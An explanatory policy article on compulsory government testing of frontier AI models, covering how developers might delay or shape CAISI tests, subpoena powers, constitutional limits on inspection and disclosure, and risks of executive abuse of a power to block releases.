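A developer could delay the testers by supplying the wrong version of a model or taking a week to answer a question, then release the model untested once the deadline passed. A better rule would start the testing period only when CAISI had received everything it needed, and pause it whenever the developer caused a delay.

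The blueprint would require developers to publish CAISI's findings and explain how they had responded, which could spare CAISI from having to choose between speaking out and staying on good terms with them. But Khan warns that companies could use redactions to hide almost anything. She recommends giving a regulator the full version in confidence and having someone other than the company settle disputes over what to remove.

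Khan also worries about CAISI developing its test methods with the companies it tests. If developers persuaded CAISI to measure only the dangers on which their models did well, a compulsory test would produce reassuring results even if nobody softened the report. CAISI needs the companies' expertise, so she proposes letting them contribute while CAISI publishes its methods, has outsiders check those methods and makes the final decisions.

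### How a subpoena works

An administrative subpoena is a demand for documents or testimony that an agency issues under authority from Congress, usually without asking a judge first. If a company refuses, the agency normally has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. If the company then disobeys the court, it can face penalties for contempt.

Courts usually enforce an agency's demand for information. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court asked only whether the inquiry fell within the agency's authority, the demand was definite enough and the information was reasonably relevant. An agency does not need evidence of wrongdoing before it makes a demand. A company can still object that the demand is too broad, serves an improper purpose or covers confidential legal advice.

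A determined company could make this process last for months, so a subpoena would do little for a tester who needed to examine a model due for release next week. It is better suited to an investigation after release, and would work well against the developer that had measured 60%, because the records would still exist.

Congress can issue subpoenas without a new law, provided they serve a legitimate legislative purpose. Hashim and colleagues expected many more after Democrats took control in January 2027, in connection with a scandal at Nvidia. A committee could also subpoena CAISI's unpublished findings and compare them with CAISI's public statements. The administration might resist, citing executive privilege or classification. Even so, this is one of the few ways outsiders could learn whether an institute had held something back.

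### Constitutional limits on inspection and disclosure

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects businesses as well as homes. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand. Hotel owners who refused could go to jail, and the Court held that they must first have a chance to take their objection to a neutral decision-maker.

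The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, where officials may sometimes inspect without a warrant. In *Patel*, it said it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. The government could argue that frontier AI also poses a clear and significant danger to the public. But the Court refused to add hotels, despite long-standing rules about them. Congress would be unwise to rely on the exception for AI, which has a much shorter history of regulation.

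A testing law could avoid most of this difficulty by letting a developer challenge a demand before an administrative judge within a few days, with no penalty until the judge had ruled. In *Patel*, the Court suggested that officers could guard a hotel's register if they suspected the owner would alter it before the hearing. An AI law could similarly make the developer preserve the version that officials wanted to test. The MONITOR Act's licence may raise fewer problems than a surprise inspection, because a company would submit its own model in order to sell it.

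Trade secret law limits what testers can publish more than what they can see. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe a company compensation if it discloses secrets it had promised to keep confidential. Monsanto had no claim to compensation for data it submitted when the law did not guarantee confidentiality.

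A federal employee who discloses a company's secrets without legal authority commits a crime that can lead to dismissal and up to a year in prison. Without clear rules, government testers would therefore have a personal reason to be cautious about what they report. Congress could protect candid testers by stating in advance which kinds of finding they may publish. A public report could usually describe a dangerous ability without revealing the model's design.

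Laws that make companies publish reports also face a First Amendment objection. Courts are fairly tolerant of rules that require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that parts of a California law were probably unconstitutional because they made social media companies explain how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech. A test score is closer to a plain fact than those explanations are. A required opinion about whether a risk is "acceptable" would be easier to challenge in court. Giving results to a regulator in confidence would probably cause fewer problems than publishing them.

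Blocking a release is legally riskier, at least if publishing a model counts as speech. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, but how far that reasoning extends to AI models is unsettled. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required that licensing decisions be quick, that courts review them promptly and that the censor bear the burden of proof. If similar rules applied to AI, a licensing system that could leave a developer waiting indefinitely would be vulnerable. A deadline weakens a compulsory test but might help it survive in court, which is another reason to favour one short extension over an open-ended delay.

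### Giving the White House another weapon

The Commerce Department's use of export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models suggests how an administration could abuse a power to test and block models. Officials could test a critic's model more harshly, take longer over it or leak an embarrassing result. A developer that feared this might flatter the president or drop a lawsuit, even if nobody had threatened it. The commerce secretary, to whom CAISI answers, would also gain the power to block models.

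The July FRONTIER Act gave its regulator little protection. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the bill created the official who would carry it out in a single line among its definitions, and let the commerce secretary choose that person. Congress would also struggle to protect a single regulator from dismissal. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred the president from removing the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau without good cause.

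OpenAI's blueprint would meet the objection by denying CAISI any power to stop a release. Khan acknowledges that this avoids a single government censor, but considers it a serious loss for safety. Private verifiers offer another protection, because the White House would find it harder to control several organisations than one office. However, the bills that use verifiers would still leave the government to decide whether to block a release, and officials could pressure verifiers through their licences.

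The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process and say its emergency power is limited to models that pose a serious and immediate danger. For a test to be fair, the law would also need to limit officials' discretion before any emergency arises. It could require tests of every model above a published threshold, so that officials could not single out companies they disliked. CAISI could send its technical findings to the commerce secretary, an inspector general and Congress at the same time. The secretary would then have to explain any decision that contradicted the findings, and a court could review that decision within days.

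Supporters of a law can reply that the administration can already use export controls against AI models, and did so in June without a published standard or a hearing. A statute with clear tests and appeals would improve on that, but only if officials had to follow it. Unless Congress also restricted export controls against models that had passed, the Commerce Department could approve a model after a fair test and still force it off the market with a confidential letter.
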